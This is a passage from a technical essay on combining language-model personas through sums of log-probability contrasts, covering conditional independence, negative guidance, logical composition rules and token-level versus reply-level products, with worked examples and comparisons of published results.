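The mushroom example cannot properly test the independence assumption, because length and warnings are also unrelated in its base distribution. In the next example, formality and coldness are related. The base model declines the invitation in one of four ways, and most of its formal replies are cold. Nine in ten readers notice a trait that is present, and one in ten report a trait that is absent. P(formal|x) is the share of readers who would call reply x formal.

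| Reply | Base p(x) | P(formal\|x) | P(warm\|x) | Formal persona | Warm persona | Both contrasts added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual, cold | 0.40 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.095 | 0.118 | 3% |
| Formal, cold | 0.30 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.643 | 0.088 | 21% |
| Casual, warm | 0.20 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.048 | 0.529 | 14% |
| Formal, warm | 0.10 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.214 | 0.265 | 62% |

We can check the last column by conditioning on both labels directly. If different readers decide on the two labels, the formal warm reply gets both with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, each reply with only one trait gets both with probability 0.09, and the casual cold reply gets both with probability 0.01. Multiplying by the base probabilities gives 0.081, 0.027, 0.018 and 0.004, which sum to 0.130. The formal warm reply's share is 0.081 / 0.130, or 62%.

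Across all base replies, 42% get the label "formal" and 34% get "warm". If the labels were independent, 14.3% of replies would get both, but only 13.0% do. The traits are therefore dependent in the population, but the sum of contrasts is still exactly the conjunction. This is because the dependence comes entirely from how often the base writes each kind of reply, which is already included in the formula through p(x).

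The formal persona writes formal replies 86% of the time, and the warm persona writes warm ones 79% of the time. In the exact conjunction, these shares fall to 83% and 76%, which is the dilution mentioned above.

The example also shows that conditioning on both labels is different from getting a judge's approval. If new readers label replies drawn from the exact conjunction, only 54% get both labels again, because some replies passed the original filter by mistake. A program that always printed the formal warm reply would score 81%, even though it would not be sampling from the conjunction.

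### Breaking the assumption

Now suppose that the same reader assigns both labels to a reply, and that one reader in ten gets both wrong. Each label is still right nine times in ten, so the two personas and the sum of their contrasts don't change. But the casual cold reply now gets both labels one time in ten instead of one in a hundred, and replies with only one of the traits never get both. The true conjunction becomes 31% casual cold and 69% formal warm.

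The table compares this with two other ways the labels might be related. In the third row, readers who mistake the casual cold reply for a formal one are also more likely to mistake it for a warm one, so 4.2% of readers make both mistakes instead of 1%. In the last row, R is 10/9 for every reply.

| How the labels relate, given the reply | Casual, cold | Formal, cold | Casual, warm | Formal, warm | Share of base replies with both labels |
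|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 3% | 21% | 14% | 62% | 13.0% |
| A careless reader gets both wrong | 31% | 0% | 0% | 69% | 13.0% |
| Extra double mistakes on casual cold | 12% | 19% | 13% | 57% | 14.3% |
| R = 10/9 for every reply | 3% | 21% | 14% | 62% | 14.4% |

The sum of contrasts gives 3%, 21%, 14% and 62% in all four cases, because the two personas are the same in all of them. So it is wrong about the careless reader, even though the population figures (42% formal, 34% warm, 13.0% both) are the same as in the independent case. With the extra double mistakes, the sum is wrong again, although the traits are exactly independent in the population (14.3% is 42% of 34%). Independence in the population is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for the sum to be right.

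When R is 10/9 for every reply, the sum is exact even though the labels are dependent given each reply. The sum is not exact for other combinations of the same traits. If the developer wanted formal replies that are not warm, the corresponding R would vary from reply to reply.

### How large the error can be

Two inequalities, the Fréchet bounds, limit how far P(a,b|x) can be from the product of the separate probabilities:

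max( 0, P(a|x) + P(b|x) − 1 ) ≤ P(a,b|x) ≤ min( P(a|x), P(b|x) )

The upper limit holds because a text can't have both traits more often than it has either one. For the lower limit, if 90% of readers call a reply formal and 90% call it warm, then at most 20% leave out one or both labels, so at least 80% call it both formal and warm.

For the formal warm reply, P(a,b|x) must be between 0.8 and 0.9. Independence gives 0.81, so R is between 0.99 and 1.11. For the casual cold reply, the limits are 0 and 0.1 and independence gives 0.01, so R is between 0 and 10. In general, the sum is almost correct for texts that clearly show both traits. The errors come from texts that show neither, which matter because they can be very common under the base. With the worst combination of limits in each direction, the true share of formal warm replies could be anywhere from 47% to 100%, while the sum gives 62%.

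Adding traits widens the range of possible values for the probability of having them all. With three traits at 0.9 each, this probability is between 0.7 and 0.9, and is 0.73 if the traits are independent. With ten, it is between 0 and 0.9, and is 0.35 if they are independent.

The limits coincide when the text fully determines a trait, meaning P(a|x) is 0 or 1 for every text. R is then 1 wherever it is defined, and the traits are conditionally independent given the text, whatever their correlation in the population. "Under fifty words" is such a trait, because a program can check it. A persona conditioned on such a trait would never write a text without it, but personas from prompts are rarely that strict.

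A common cause can make R vary a lot. In the word-choice example, both readers' prompts mentioned science. Suppose the presence of either reader implies that the reply is about science, and that the two readers are independent given the topic and the first word. Then R(x) = 1 / P(science|x). If a quarter of base replies are about science, and those science replies begin with "tensors" 40% of the time, "magnets" 40% and "gardens" 20%, R is 1 for the two scientific words and 16 for "gardens". The probability of "gardens" is 25% under the true conjunction but 2% under the sum of contrasts.

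### Which independence the papers assume

Many papers give this derivation, but they state its assumption differently. In their main text, Liu, Li and colleagues assume that the concepts are "conditionally independent given x", which is what the derivation needs. Their appendix starts the same derivation from "a set of independent concepts". A reader who took the appendix literally might check whether smiling and wearing glasses are correlated among people, which doesn't affect whether the formula is exact. *Exploring Compositional Visual Generation with Latent Classifier Guidance* (Shi, Ni and colleagues, 2023) also assumes that the conditions are "independent of each other", although its factorisation requires independence given the sample.

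Stirling, Willcocks and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Image Generation with Composed Parallel Token Prediction*, are more careful. Their model represents an image as a grid of tokens and fills in several at a time, so its outputs are probabilities over a vocabulary, like those of a language model. They state that the conditions are independent given the output x, and write this as

P(c₁,c₂|x) ∝ P(c₁|x) · P(c₂|x)

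The proportionality sign can be read in two ways. If x is fixed and the conditions vary, both sides must sum to one over all combinations of conditions, so the constant is 1 and the statement is ordinary conditional independence. If the conditions are fixed and x varies, the statement means only that R is the same for every x, and this weaker condition is all the derivation needs. Stirling and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption may fail in practice, for example because the training data is biased, and suggest that adjusting the weights could partly compensate. Weights can't do this in general, because each weight multiplies a single persona's contrast, while log R(x) depends on the two traits together.

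Both papers measure how often a classifier detects the requested attributes in an image. With three facial attributes, the method of Liu, Li and colleagues succeeded 69% of the time, compared with 27% for GLIDE. Stirling and colleagues reached 99%. These results are strong evidence that the sum can produce images with several requested attributes, but much weaker evidence that it gives the conjunction. A method could produce the right attributes in almost every image and still get the proportions of other features wrong.

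For text generation, *FUDGE* (Yang and Klein, 2021) trains small predictors to estimate, from an unfinished text, whether the finished text will have some property, and adds their log-probabilities to those of a language model. One task was to complete a rhyming couplet, given the first line. The second line had to be in iambic pentameter, rhyme with the first and end a sentence. Yang and Klein argue that these properties "should be roughly independent" and on that basis also assume that they are conditionally independent.

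The inference doesn't hold in general, but its conclusion is true for finished lines because a rule-based checker computes each property from the line alone. The properties are therefore conditionally independent given the line, even if metre and rhyme are strongly correlated in English verse. The predictors work on unfinished lines, which don't yet determine any of the properties, so conditional independence could fail there. The system still met all three requirements for 44% of 154 couplets from Shakespeare's sonnets, compared with 21% for a model fine-tuned on the task.

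*Enhanced Controllability of Diffusion Models via Feature Disentanglement and Realism-Enhanced Sampling Methods* (Cho, Ravi et al., 2023) makes the opposite inference. It concludes that face shape and gender are not independent given an image, because men tend to have squarer jaws than women. But if a photograph shows the jaw clearly and leaves no doubt about the person's gender, learning one adds nothing about the other. The correlation would matter for a blurred photograph, or for the noisy intermediate images in a diffusion model.

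Su, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) give the clearest statement of the conditional independence assumption for language-model prompts in *Naive Bayes-based Context Extension for Large Language Models*. They wanted to give a model more worked examples than fit into its context window, so they divided the examples among several windows and combined the predictions. They write the assumption as an equation, derive the same formula for n contexts, and say that the assumption limits its practical use. Their final system doesn't use the sum. At each step, it picks the window whose prediction is least uncertain, multiplies that log-probability by 1.25 and subtracts 0.25 times the log-probability without any context. In the terms used here, this is a single contrast with strength 1.25. With nine windows, the system raised LLaMA-7B's accuracy at classifying questions from 83% to 89%, but this result doesn't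 test the sum they derived.

### Independence in trained models

Even if traits are conditionally independent in the world, they may not be in a model's distributions. Gaudi, Sreekumar and Boddeti (2025) tested this in *CoInD* with a diffusion model that generates coloured handwritten digits. They requested a digit and a colour both by giving the model the two labels at once and by combining its separate distributions for the digit and the colour with the product formula. Classifiers then checked the digit and colour of the generated images.

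| Combinations in the training data | Both labels at once | Product formula |
|---|---|---|
| All equally common | 99.98% | 98.15% |
| All present, some rarer | 99.98% | 86.10% |
| Some missing | 33.14% | 7.40% |

They also compared the probability the model implies for each pair of attributes with the product of the probabilities it implies for the two attributes separately. The gap grew from 0.16 to 0.30 to 2.75 down the three rows. They call this gap the Jensen–Shannon divergence, but that cannot exceed one bit, so the values must be on some other scale and only their order is informative. *Compositional World Knowledge leads to High Utility Synthetic data* (2025) found that models trained on photographs of celebrities' faces also learn spurious dependencies from the training data.

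Gaudi and colleagues attribute the failures to dependence between the attributes in the training data. This dependence alone should not matter as long as every combination occurs. A finished image determines both its digit and its colour, so R is 1, and a model that had learned its training distribution perfectly would get an exact conjunction from the product even if some combinations were rare. The drop from 99.98% to 86.10% must therefore come from errors in what the model learned, or from the noisy intermediate images, in which neither attribute is visible yet. The experiment still shows that uneven data make the product less reliable in practice. Gaudi and colleagues remedy this by adding a penalty during training for departures from conditional independence, but a developer who only writes prompts cannot do that.

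### Estimating R from a joint prompt

Cho and colleagues write the missing term as a ratio of distributions that a model can supply:

R(x) ∝ p(x|a,b) · p(x) / ( p(x|a) · p(x|b) )

The formula contains p(x|a,b), the distribution that the sum was meant to provide. Anyone who has this distribution can sample from it directly instead of using the sum. In practice, the nearest substitute for it is the model's response to a joint prompt, and R then measures how far the sum is from that response.

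Cho's method combines separate contrasts with a joint condition, and a number λ sets the joint condition's share. For pictures of animals, the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower for more realistic ones, was 10.57 with separate contrasts alone, 9.75 at λ = 0.9 and 8.58 with the joint condition alone. When the image model Stable Diffusion was asked for a yellow flower and a red bird, separate contrasts usually overlaid one on the other, whereas including the full sentence as a joint condition gave more natural arrangements. These results favour the joint condition when a picture contains two objects, but formality and warmth are properties of the whole text, so there is less reason to expect separate contrasts to fail in the same way.

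Oyama, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors*, come close to measuring R for language models. They recorded the log-probability that each model gave each reply in a fixed set of prompts and replies. They then repeated this with "Let's think step by step." added to the prompt, with the prompt given twice, and with both changes. The shift in log-probabilities from both changes together was approximately the sum of the shifts from each change alone. If we treat the combined prompt as the conjunction, log R was therefore roughly constant.

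This is encouraging, but neither change gives the model a persona, and repeating a prompt adds no new request that could conflict with another. The plot also shows the shifts only in the plane spanned by the average shifts from each change alone, so any part of the combined shift outside that plane would not appear.

Evidence about personalities is less favourable, though it comes from a different method. In *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions*, Zai, Wang and colleagues (2026) steered three models by adding vectors to their internal activations instead of their logits. They extracted a vector for each of several personality tendencies and separate vectors for joint targets. The vectors for the matching individual tendencies approximated a joint vector better than vectors for unrelated tendencies did, but left a substantial part of it unexplained.

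### Keeping each persona's own share

A developer might instead want the combined text to be formal as often as the formal persona is, and warm as often as the warm persona is. *Compositional Generalization in Autoregressive Models via Logit Composition* (Kumar, Bucarelli and Natale, 2026) adopts this standard and calls it projective composition. This standard differs from conditioning. In the invitation example, the exact conjunction lowers the share of formal replies from 86% to 83%, so it isn't a projective composition. In the mushroom example, the product meets both standards, since warnings and short replies each stay at 80%.

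Kumar and colleagues prove that p₁p₂/p₀ is a projective composition if each persona differs from the base only at its own set of positions in the text, and what it writes there is independent of the rest. In their simplest example, the base copies a string unchanged, one model copies it but changes every A to B, and another changes every C to D. At any position, at most one of the ratios p₁/p₀ and p₂/p₀ differs from 1, so the product matches whichever model differs from the base there, and the combined model makes both changes.

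A second theorem allows the positions to depend on what the model has written so far, as when a proof needs one trigonometric identity at one step and another later. It still requires that the two never apply at the same step. A persona that only changes the greeting and one that only changes the sign-off could meet this condition. Formality and warmth do not, because both affect word choice throughout a reply. They also affect each other in the invitation example, where 30% of base replies are warm but only 26% of the formal persona's are, so the formal contrast already pushes slightly away from warmth.

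## Subtracting a persona, and strengths other than one

Developers often want text without a trait, such as a chatbot that never sounds like a salesman. The formula for a sum of contrasts seems to cover this case, because a strength can be negative. Subtracting the contrast for persona b at strength one gives p(x)²/p(x|b), which by Bayes' rule is proportional to

p(x) / P(b|x)

This is the base divided by the implied classifier. Replies that lack the trait follow a different distribution:

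p(x | not b) ∝ p(x) · (1 − P(b|x))

Both formulas penalise text that resembles b, but they differ in how they treat text that doesn't. If P(b|x) falls from 0.1 to 0.001, the factor 1 − P(b|x) rises only from 0.9 to 0.999, because the text was already acceptable. The factor used in subtraction, 1/P(b|x), rises from 10 to 1,000. Subtraction therefore keeps rewarding text for being less like b, long after readers would have stopped noticing b in it.

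In the invitation example, the two formulas happen to agree because readers call each reply formal with probability 0.1 or 0.9, and these add up to one. Now suppose a developer wants replies that are not formal, and one base reply in a hundred is a row of emoji, which one reader in a thousand would call formal.

| Reply | Base | P(formal\|x) | Conditioned on "not formal" | Formal contrast subtracted |
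|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual, cold | 0.39 | 0.1 | 60% | 24% |
| Formal, cold | 0.30 | 0.9 | 5% | 2% |
| Casual, warm | 0.20 | 0.1 | 31% | 12% |
| Formal, warm | 0.10 | 0.9 | 2% | 1% |
| Row of emoji | 0.01 | 0.001 | 2% | 61% |

Subtraction does remove formality, but most of the replies are now emoji.

The correct distribution can also be written as (p(x) − P(b)·p(x|b)) / (1 − P(b)). Conditioning on absence therefore subtracts probabilities, whereas a negative contrast subtracts log-probabilities. The correct result also depends on P(b), how common the persona is. If the cautious adviser writes a fifth of the mushroom replies, removing that adviser lowers the share of replies with a warning from 20% to 5%. If the adviser writes only one reply in a hundred, the share falls only to 19.4%. Subtracting the contrast gives 1.5% in both cases, because its formula doesn't include P(b).

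Subtracting probabilities can produce a negative probability when the persona comes from a prompt. For example, if the prompted adviser assigned a probability of 0.9 to the long reply with a warning, subtraction would leave that reply with 0.16 − 0.18 = −0.02.

### Opposite personas multiply by odds

An opposed pair of prompts includes a subtraction, so it has a similar effect. As with the STEM prompts, the ratio is proportional to odds. If the reference is the base conditioned on the absence of trait a, these odds are P(a|x) / (1 − P(a|x)). As P(a|x) rises from 0.9 to 0.99 to 0.999, the odds rise from 9 to 99 to 999, so an opposed pair favours unmistakable examples of a trait over merely clear ones.

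In the original invitation example, adding a formal-minus-informal contrast and a warm-minus-cold one multiplies the formal warm reply's weight by 9 × 9 = 81. Replies with only one of the traits keep their base weight, since 9 × 1/9 = 1, and the casual cold reply's weight is divided by 81. The formal warm reply ends up with 94% of the probability, compared with 62% in the exact conjunction. Opposed prompts cancel a shared topic well, but combining them this way is no longer conditioning on the traits, even if all the independence assumptions hold.

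### What a strength does

A contrast with the base as reference and strength w multiplies the base by P(a|x)^w. When w is a whole number, this factor can be read as the probability of w separate judgements agreeing. For example, P(formal|x)³ is the probability that three readers, judging separately, all call the reply formal, so strength 3 gives the replies that would pass three independent tests for formality. But the formula actually counts a single judgement from the model three times.

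| Reply | Strength 1, base as reference | Strength 1, opposite as reference | Strength 3, base as reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casual, cold | 3% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Formal, cold | 21% | 3% | 0.4% |
| Casual, warm | 14% | 2% | 0.3% |
| Formal, warm | 62% | 94% | 99% |

High strengths appeal to developers because they raise the share of replies that get both labels from new readers, from 54% in the first column to 77% in the second and 80.5% in the third. Settings that move away from the conjunction will therefore score better on tests that count how often a classifier finds the traits. But high strengths also reduce variety, because the base probability stays at the first power while the classifier's exponent grows. At very high strengths only the replies with the highest P(a|x) remain, however rare they were, and pushing one trait this hard can also weaken another.

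Other strengths have no such interpretation. A strength of 1.5 would correspond to one and a half readers, which is meaningless, and a strength of 0.5 discounts the evidence by an amount that has to be chosen on other grounds. Dekoninck and colleagues similarly object that text-steering methods in general use the strength as an ad hoc exponent, which loses its Bayesian interpretation, for example when the developer steers away from an attribute.

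Exponents also magnify the model's mistakes. A nonsense token that the persona prompt makes five times likelier has its weight multiplied by 125 at strength 3. *PREADD* (Pei, Yang and Klein, 2023) found that strengths beyond about 2.5 in either direction tended to produce degenerate text, mostly when steering towards a trait. It suggests a cut-off for unlikely tokens, as in DExperts.

To steer away from a trait, it is safer to raise the probability of its absence to a power than to subtract its contrast at a higher strength. *Asymptotically Exact Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models via Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Takagi and Sugiyama, 2026) defines its target as p(x)·(1 − P(b|x))^λ. At λ = 1 this is conditioning on absence, and at λ = 3 it requires three independent readers all to miss the trait. In the emoji example, λ = 3 reduces formal replies to 0.1% and leaves emoji replies at 2%.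 Subtracting the formal contrast at strength 3 instead makes more than 99.9% of the replies emoji.

### Dynamic negative guidance

Image generators have used plain subtraction for years under the name of negative prompting. A user who asks for a gentleman without a moustache tends to get one with a moustache, so the user types "a moustache" into a second box and the program subtracts its contrast. *Dynamic Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models* (Koulischer, Deleu and colleagues, 2024) points out that for images, dividing by P(b|x) may not define a distribution, because the total can be infinite. A language model with a finite vocabulary doesn't have this problem at a single token, but the division still over-rewards tokens for which P(b|x) is very small.

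They start from 1 − P(b|x) instead. For the gradient that a diffusion model needs, the chain rule gives

∇ log(1 − P(b|x)) = −( P(b|x) / (1 − P(b|x)) ) · ∇ log P(b|x)

The last factor is the ordinary contrast for b. Negating b therefore means subtracting this contrast with a strength that keeps changing as the image forms. The strength is 0.01 when b has a 1% chance of appearing and 9 when the chance is 90%. It is 1 when the chance is 50%, so a fixed strength of one is right only in that case.

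The program also has to estimate P(b|x) while the image is still mostly noise. After each denoising step, it compares how well the undesired model and the ordinary model predicted the step, and updates its estimate by Bayes' rule. With text, the same procedure would add up the persona contrasts of the tokens written so far.

On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the method removed a class with less damage to image quality and to the balance of the other classes than negative prompting did. In a smaller trial with Stable Diffusion, both methods could remove an egg from a picture of an English breakfast. When the negative prompt was irrelevant, such as a skyline, plain subtraction still altered the picture, but with the dynamic strength, which fell to about zero, the picture barely changed. This trial had only five prompts and no automatic check that the unwanted object had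 gone.

The weak point is the strength, because a small error in the estimated probability can change it a lot. If the true probability is 0.95 and the program estimates 0.98, the strength is 49 instead of 19. *Concept Removal Guidance* (2026) makes this criticism, and adds that for open-ended prompts the absence of a concept isn't one coherent class.

Takagi and Sugiyama compared the methods on a problem where the correct distribution is known exactly. Their data were points in twelve clusters, three of them forbidden. They measured how much probability remained on the forbidden condition, and how far the points would have to move to match the correct distribution.

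| Method | Probability left on the forbidden condition | Distance from the correct distribution |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 25.3% | 3.6 |
| Plain subtraction, strength 1 | 1.8% | 20.5 |
| Dynamic strength, multiplied by 1 | 5.2% | 1.6 |
| Dynamic strength, multiplied by 2 | 1.5% | 3.5 |
| Takagi and Sugiyama's method | 1.2% | 1.8 |
| Sampler given the exact answer | 1.2% | 1.5 |

Plain subtraction removed the forbidden points by crowding the rest into a few clusters, which left the distribution further from the target than no steering did. Takagi and Sugiyama's method generates many samples in parallel, trains a classifier on them as it goes, and uses the classifier to reweight and resample them. They prove that the method approaches the target as the number of samples grows. It used 1,024 samples here, which would be a lot of replies for a chatbot to generate in parallel.

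### LogDiff's rules for AND, OR and NOT

*Logical Guidance for the Exact Composition of Diffusion Models* (Alesiani, Warrell and colleagues, 2026) extends the changing weight to whole logical formulas. For every part of a formula, its method, LogDiff, tracks the probability P that the finished image will satisfy that part, given the current noisy image, and the gradient s of log P. For a single attribute, s is the usual contrast. The values for compound formulas follow from these rules.

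| Formula | Probability | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | P_A · P_B | s_A + s_B |
| not A | 1 − P_A | −( P_A / (1 − P_A) ) · s_A |
| A or B, independent | P_A + P_B − P_A·P_B | ( P_A(1 − P_B)·s_A + P_B(1 − P_A)·s_B ) / ( P_A + P_B − P_A·P_B ) |
| A or B, never both | P_A + P_B | ( P_A·s_A + P_B·s_B ) / ( P_A + P_B ) |

Each rule returns both quantities, so its output can go into another rule, and formulas can nest to any depth. The AND rule is the unweighted sum of contrasts at strength one, because the logarithm of a product is a sum. The logarithms of the other operations aren't simple sums. The OR rules give more weight to the attribute that the image already resembles.

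The rules are exact if, at every noise level, the parts joined by AND are conditionally independent given the noisy image, and the parts joined by OR are either conditionally independent or mutually exclusive. Formulas that break these conditions can sometimes be rewritten to meet them. For example, any request about colour and shape can be written as a list of permitted colour-shape pairs joined by OR. The pairs are mutually exclusive, and each joins a colour and a shape by AND, so the rules are exact if colour and shape are conditionally independent. LogDiff still has to assume this independence.

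Alesiani and colleagues obtained the probabilities from a classifier trained on noisy images or from the diffusion model itself. They compared LogDiff against fixed weights of −1 for NOT and one half each for OR. The figures are the percentages of images that satisfied the formula according to a classifier, for coloured handwritten digits and for simple three-dimensional shapes.

| Request | Digits: unsteered / fixed / LogDiff | Shapes: unsteered / fixed / LogDiff |
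|---|---|---|
| AND | 0.9 / 80.4 / 80.4 | 1.3 / 82.4 / 82.4 |
| NOT | 90.0 / 99.5 / 96.5 | 87.5 / 98.7 / 96.4 |
| OR, never both | 19.2 / 77.0 / 98.0 | 21.9 / 63.3 / 94.3 |
| OR, independent | 19.1 / 76.7 / 97.2 | 23.4 / 74.4 / 96.0 |
| Random formula with five operators | 48.9 / 75.2 / 94.4 | 33.2 / 57.9 / 87.6 |

Fixed weights did slightly better on NOT. That makes sense because the score counts only whether the forbidden attribute appears, and subtracting too much helps keep it out. On photographs of faces, where the experiment also measured realism, LogDiff did better. It satisfied the negation 80% of the time, compared with 75% for fixed weights. The Fréchet inception distance (lower is better) was 23.6 for LogDiff, 32.9 for fixed weights and 21.6 without steering.

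The large gap on compound formulas probably comes mostly from OR, because the random formulas use only ANDs and ORs, and both methods use the same rule for AND. With fixed halves, a request for red or yellow could produce orange.

For someone adding personas, the AND row matters most, and LogDiff leaves it unchanged. LogDiff can still help indirectly, by replacing each wanted attribute A with "A and not B", where B is whichever rival attribute the image currently resembles most. This raised AND from 80.4% to 83.6% on digits and from 82.4% to 86.4% on shapes. A persona version might use "formal and not stilted", where "not stilted" takes effect only when the text starts to sound stilted.

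A test on drug design was less convincing. Alesiani and colleagues generated molecules meant to bind one protein and avoid another, and used docking software to predict how tightly each would bind (lower scores mean tighter binding). Scores averaged −9.01 for the target and −8.11 for the protein to avoid. Molecules meant to bind both proteins averaged −8.99 and −8.11, so the negation made no visible difference.

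### Subtraction in language models

PREADD had earlier tried plain subtraction on text. Pei and colleagues ran OPT-6.7B with and without a prefix saying that the following text was offensive, and subtracted the contrast at strength one. The formula matches DExperts with only an anti-expert, except that a prompt replaces the fine-tuned model. On 1,000 highly toxic openings, average toxicity fell from 0.375 to 0.299, compared with 0.355 for FUDGE, which uses a trained predictor. A prefix saying that the text was *not* offensive raised it to 0.441. Human raters called 44% of PREADD's continuations toxic, compared with 56% of the unsteered model's, but rated slightly fewer of PREADD's as fluent.

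Self-debiasing, which Schick, Udupa and Schütze introduced in 2021, is more selective. It also runs the model with a prompt that encourages the unwanted trait, but it penalises a token only if that prompt makes it more likely. It multiplies the token's original probability by exp(−λd), where d is the increase in probability under that prompt. Because d is a difference, not a ratio, the penalty is usually small for rare words. At λ = 10, a slur whose probability rises from 0.1% to 1% under the prompt keeps 91% of its original probability.

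Dekoninck and colleagues' union operator, which takes the higher of two models' probabilities for each token, combines this selectivity with ratios. Subtracting the union of the base and the toxic model from the base, with weight λ, and rescaling the weights as their theorem requires, leaves

- p(x), if the toxic model doesn't make the token likelier;
- p(x) · ( p(x) / p(x|b) )^(λ/(1−λ)), if it does.

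Being unlike b doesn't raise a token's probability, so the emoji would keep their small share. The exponent also makes the method strong. At λ = 0.96 it equals 24, so a token that the toxic prompt makes just 10% likelier loses nine tenths of its probability, and one that it makes twice as likely all but disappears. This is much stronger than conditioning on the absence of toxicity. If toxic text is rare, a token 10% likelier under the toxic prompt still almost always appears in harmless text, so the exact rule would barely lower its probability.

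In 2023, Dekoninck and colleagues had each method reply to 2,000 toxic messages from a 4chan forum. They measured perplexity with the unsteered model.

| Method | Llama-2-13b: toxicity / perplexity | Pythia-12b: toxicity / perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0.288 / 13.5 | 0.264 / 22.9 |
| Self-debiasing, λ = 10 | 0.251 / 15.5 | 0.230 / 27.7 |
| FUDGE | 0.234 / 14.7 | 0.212 / 24.4 |
| PREADD | 0.208 / 12.7 | 0.183 / 32.4 |
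| Union, λ = 0.96 | 0.201 / 11.1 | 0.170 / 22.9 |
| Union, λ = 0.99, plus a toxicity classifier | 0.162 / 12.9 | 0.150 / 28.0 |

The union operator reduces toxicity only slightly more than PREADD, but on Pythia it avoids PREADD's sharp rise in perplexity. GPT-4, as the judge, chose the union's replies over PREADD's 41% to 33% on Pythia, but only 40% to 38% on Llama. PREADD's weight of 0.6 in this notation is equivalent to ordinary subtraction at strength 1.5.

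A newer comparison tests how much the exact rule matters for text. Koulischer, Van De Velde and colleagues (2026), in *Online Class Posteriors for Interpretable and Controllable Discrete Diffusion*, used LLaDA-8B, a language model that fills in masked tokens in several passes instead of writing from left to right. Their rule subtracts probabilities:

p(next) − ( P / (1 − P) ) · ( p(next|b) − p(next) )

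Here P is the probability of b given the text so far, which they track from the model's own predictions. The uncorrected estimate was erratic and overconfident, so they multiplied each new piece of evidence by a factor below one. The task was to write a sentence about a topic, such as beverages, while avoiding one part of it, such as wine.

| Method | On topic, avoids the forbidden part | Mentions it | Off topic or malformed |
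|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 70% | 23% | 7% |
| Prompt saying what to avoid | 79% | 10% | 11% |
| Plain subtraction of logits | 81% | 6% | 13% |
| Subtraction of probabilities | 79% | 8% | 14% |

The last three methods are within the margin of error of one another on correct sentences. Koulischer and colleagues recommend plain subtraction to practitioners because it has one setting to tune, while their own method has three. Simply asking also worked for LLaDA, which is instruction-tuned, though it had not worked for OPT in 2023.

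The same paper found a clear difference between a fixed strength and the probability rule for antibody sequences, where no prompt is available and some families are much more common than others. A fixed strength that was right for removing a common family was much too strong for a rare one. It raised the distance from the desired population to 0.326, compared with 0.010 for the probability rule and 0.007 without steering. The text benchmark doesn't measure this distance. It only checks that a sentence about beverages avoids wine, so a method that wrote about ginger syrup every time would pass.

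## Products over tokens and products over whole replies

The argument from Bayes' rule applies to complete replies, whose probabilities are rescaled once, while a program that steers a language model rescales probabilities at every token. The two procedures use the same formula but usually give different distributions, even if the traits are independent given the finished reply.

### The constant at each prefix

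Write s for the text so far, called the prefix. For two contrasts at strength one, the combined score of a next token t, and the sum of these scores over the vocabulary, are

g(t|s) = p₁(t|s) · p₂(t|s) / p₀(t|s)

L(s) = Σₜ g(t|s)

The program picks token t with probability g(t|s) / L(s). Over a whole reply x, this gives

token-level product: q(x) = ( p₁(x) · p₂(x) / p₀(x) ) / ( L(s₁) · L(s₂) · … )

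reply-level product: q(x) = ( p₁(x) · p₂(x) / p₀(x) ) / Z

where s₁, s₂ and so on are the successive prefixes of x. Z is the same for every reply, but the product of the L(s) depends on which prefixes the reply went through. *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias* (2025) derives the token-level formula for a single contrast and notes that its constants depend on the prefix but not on the next token. They therefore cancel in the choice of one token, but not in a comparison of two replies.

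L(s) measures how well the personas agree about what comes next. It is 1 if neither persona changes the base, more than 1 if both favour the same tokens, and can fall close to 0 if each favours tokens that the other avoids.

For example, suppose each reply has two tokens, a or b followed by c or d, and the base makes all four replies equally likely. Both personas start with a or b equally often. After a, one persona writes c with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. After b, both write c or d equally often.

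| Reply | Persona 1 | Persona 2 | Token-level product | Reply-level product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a c | 0.45 | 0.05 | 25% | 13% |
| a d | 0.05 | 0.45 | 25% | 13% |
| b c | 0.25 | 0.25 | 25% | 37% |
| b d | 0.25 | 0.25 | 25% | 37% |

The token-level product starts with a half the time, since neither persona lowers its probability. The personas then disagree about whether c or d should come next. Each scores 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.18, and the two scores add up to L(a) = 0.36. The token-level product rescales them to 50% each, so the disagreement doesn't affect how often replies start with a. L(b) is 1. The reply-level product keeps the difference between L(a) and L(b), so its replies start with a only 0.36 / 1.36 = 26% of the time.

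A program could produce the reply-level product one token at a time by multiplying each token's score by the total score of all the ways to finish the reply from there. In the example, that total is 0.36 for a and 1 for b. For real text, the program would have to sum over every possible continuation. *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (Loula, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) describes the same correction in terms of an "expected future potential" and notes that computing it exactly is usually intractable.

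A single contrast at strength one, with the base as reference, avoids the problem because the combined score is then p₁(t|s), which already sums to one. At other strengths, even a single contrast is affected. *Sharpen Without Search* (2026) gives an example equivalent to strength 2 with a uniform base. The model starts with *a* 60% of the time and with *b* 40% of the time. After *a*, it writes a second *a* 90% of the time, and after *b*, it is equally likely to write *a* or *b*. Squaring token probabilities gives replies starting with *b* a 31% share, whereas squaring whole-reply probabilities gives them 21%, because no single reply that starts with *b* is very likely. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) shows that the two kinds of power differ in general, and *Power-SMC* (2026) gives the same reason as above, that the token-level procedure rescales at every token and the whole-reply procedure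 only once.

### Traits that are independent only at the end

If two traits are independent given the finished reply, the token-level product leaves out a correction equal to the ratio R from the Bayes argument, computed for the prefix instead of the reply. The token-level product is therefore exact if the traits are also independent given every prefix, which is why Alesiani and colleagues require independence at every denoising step.

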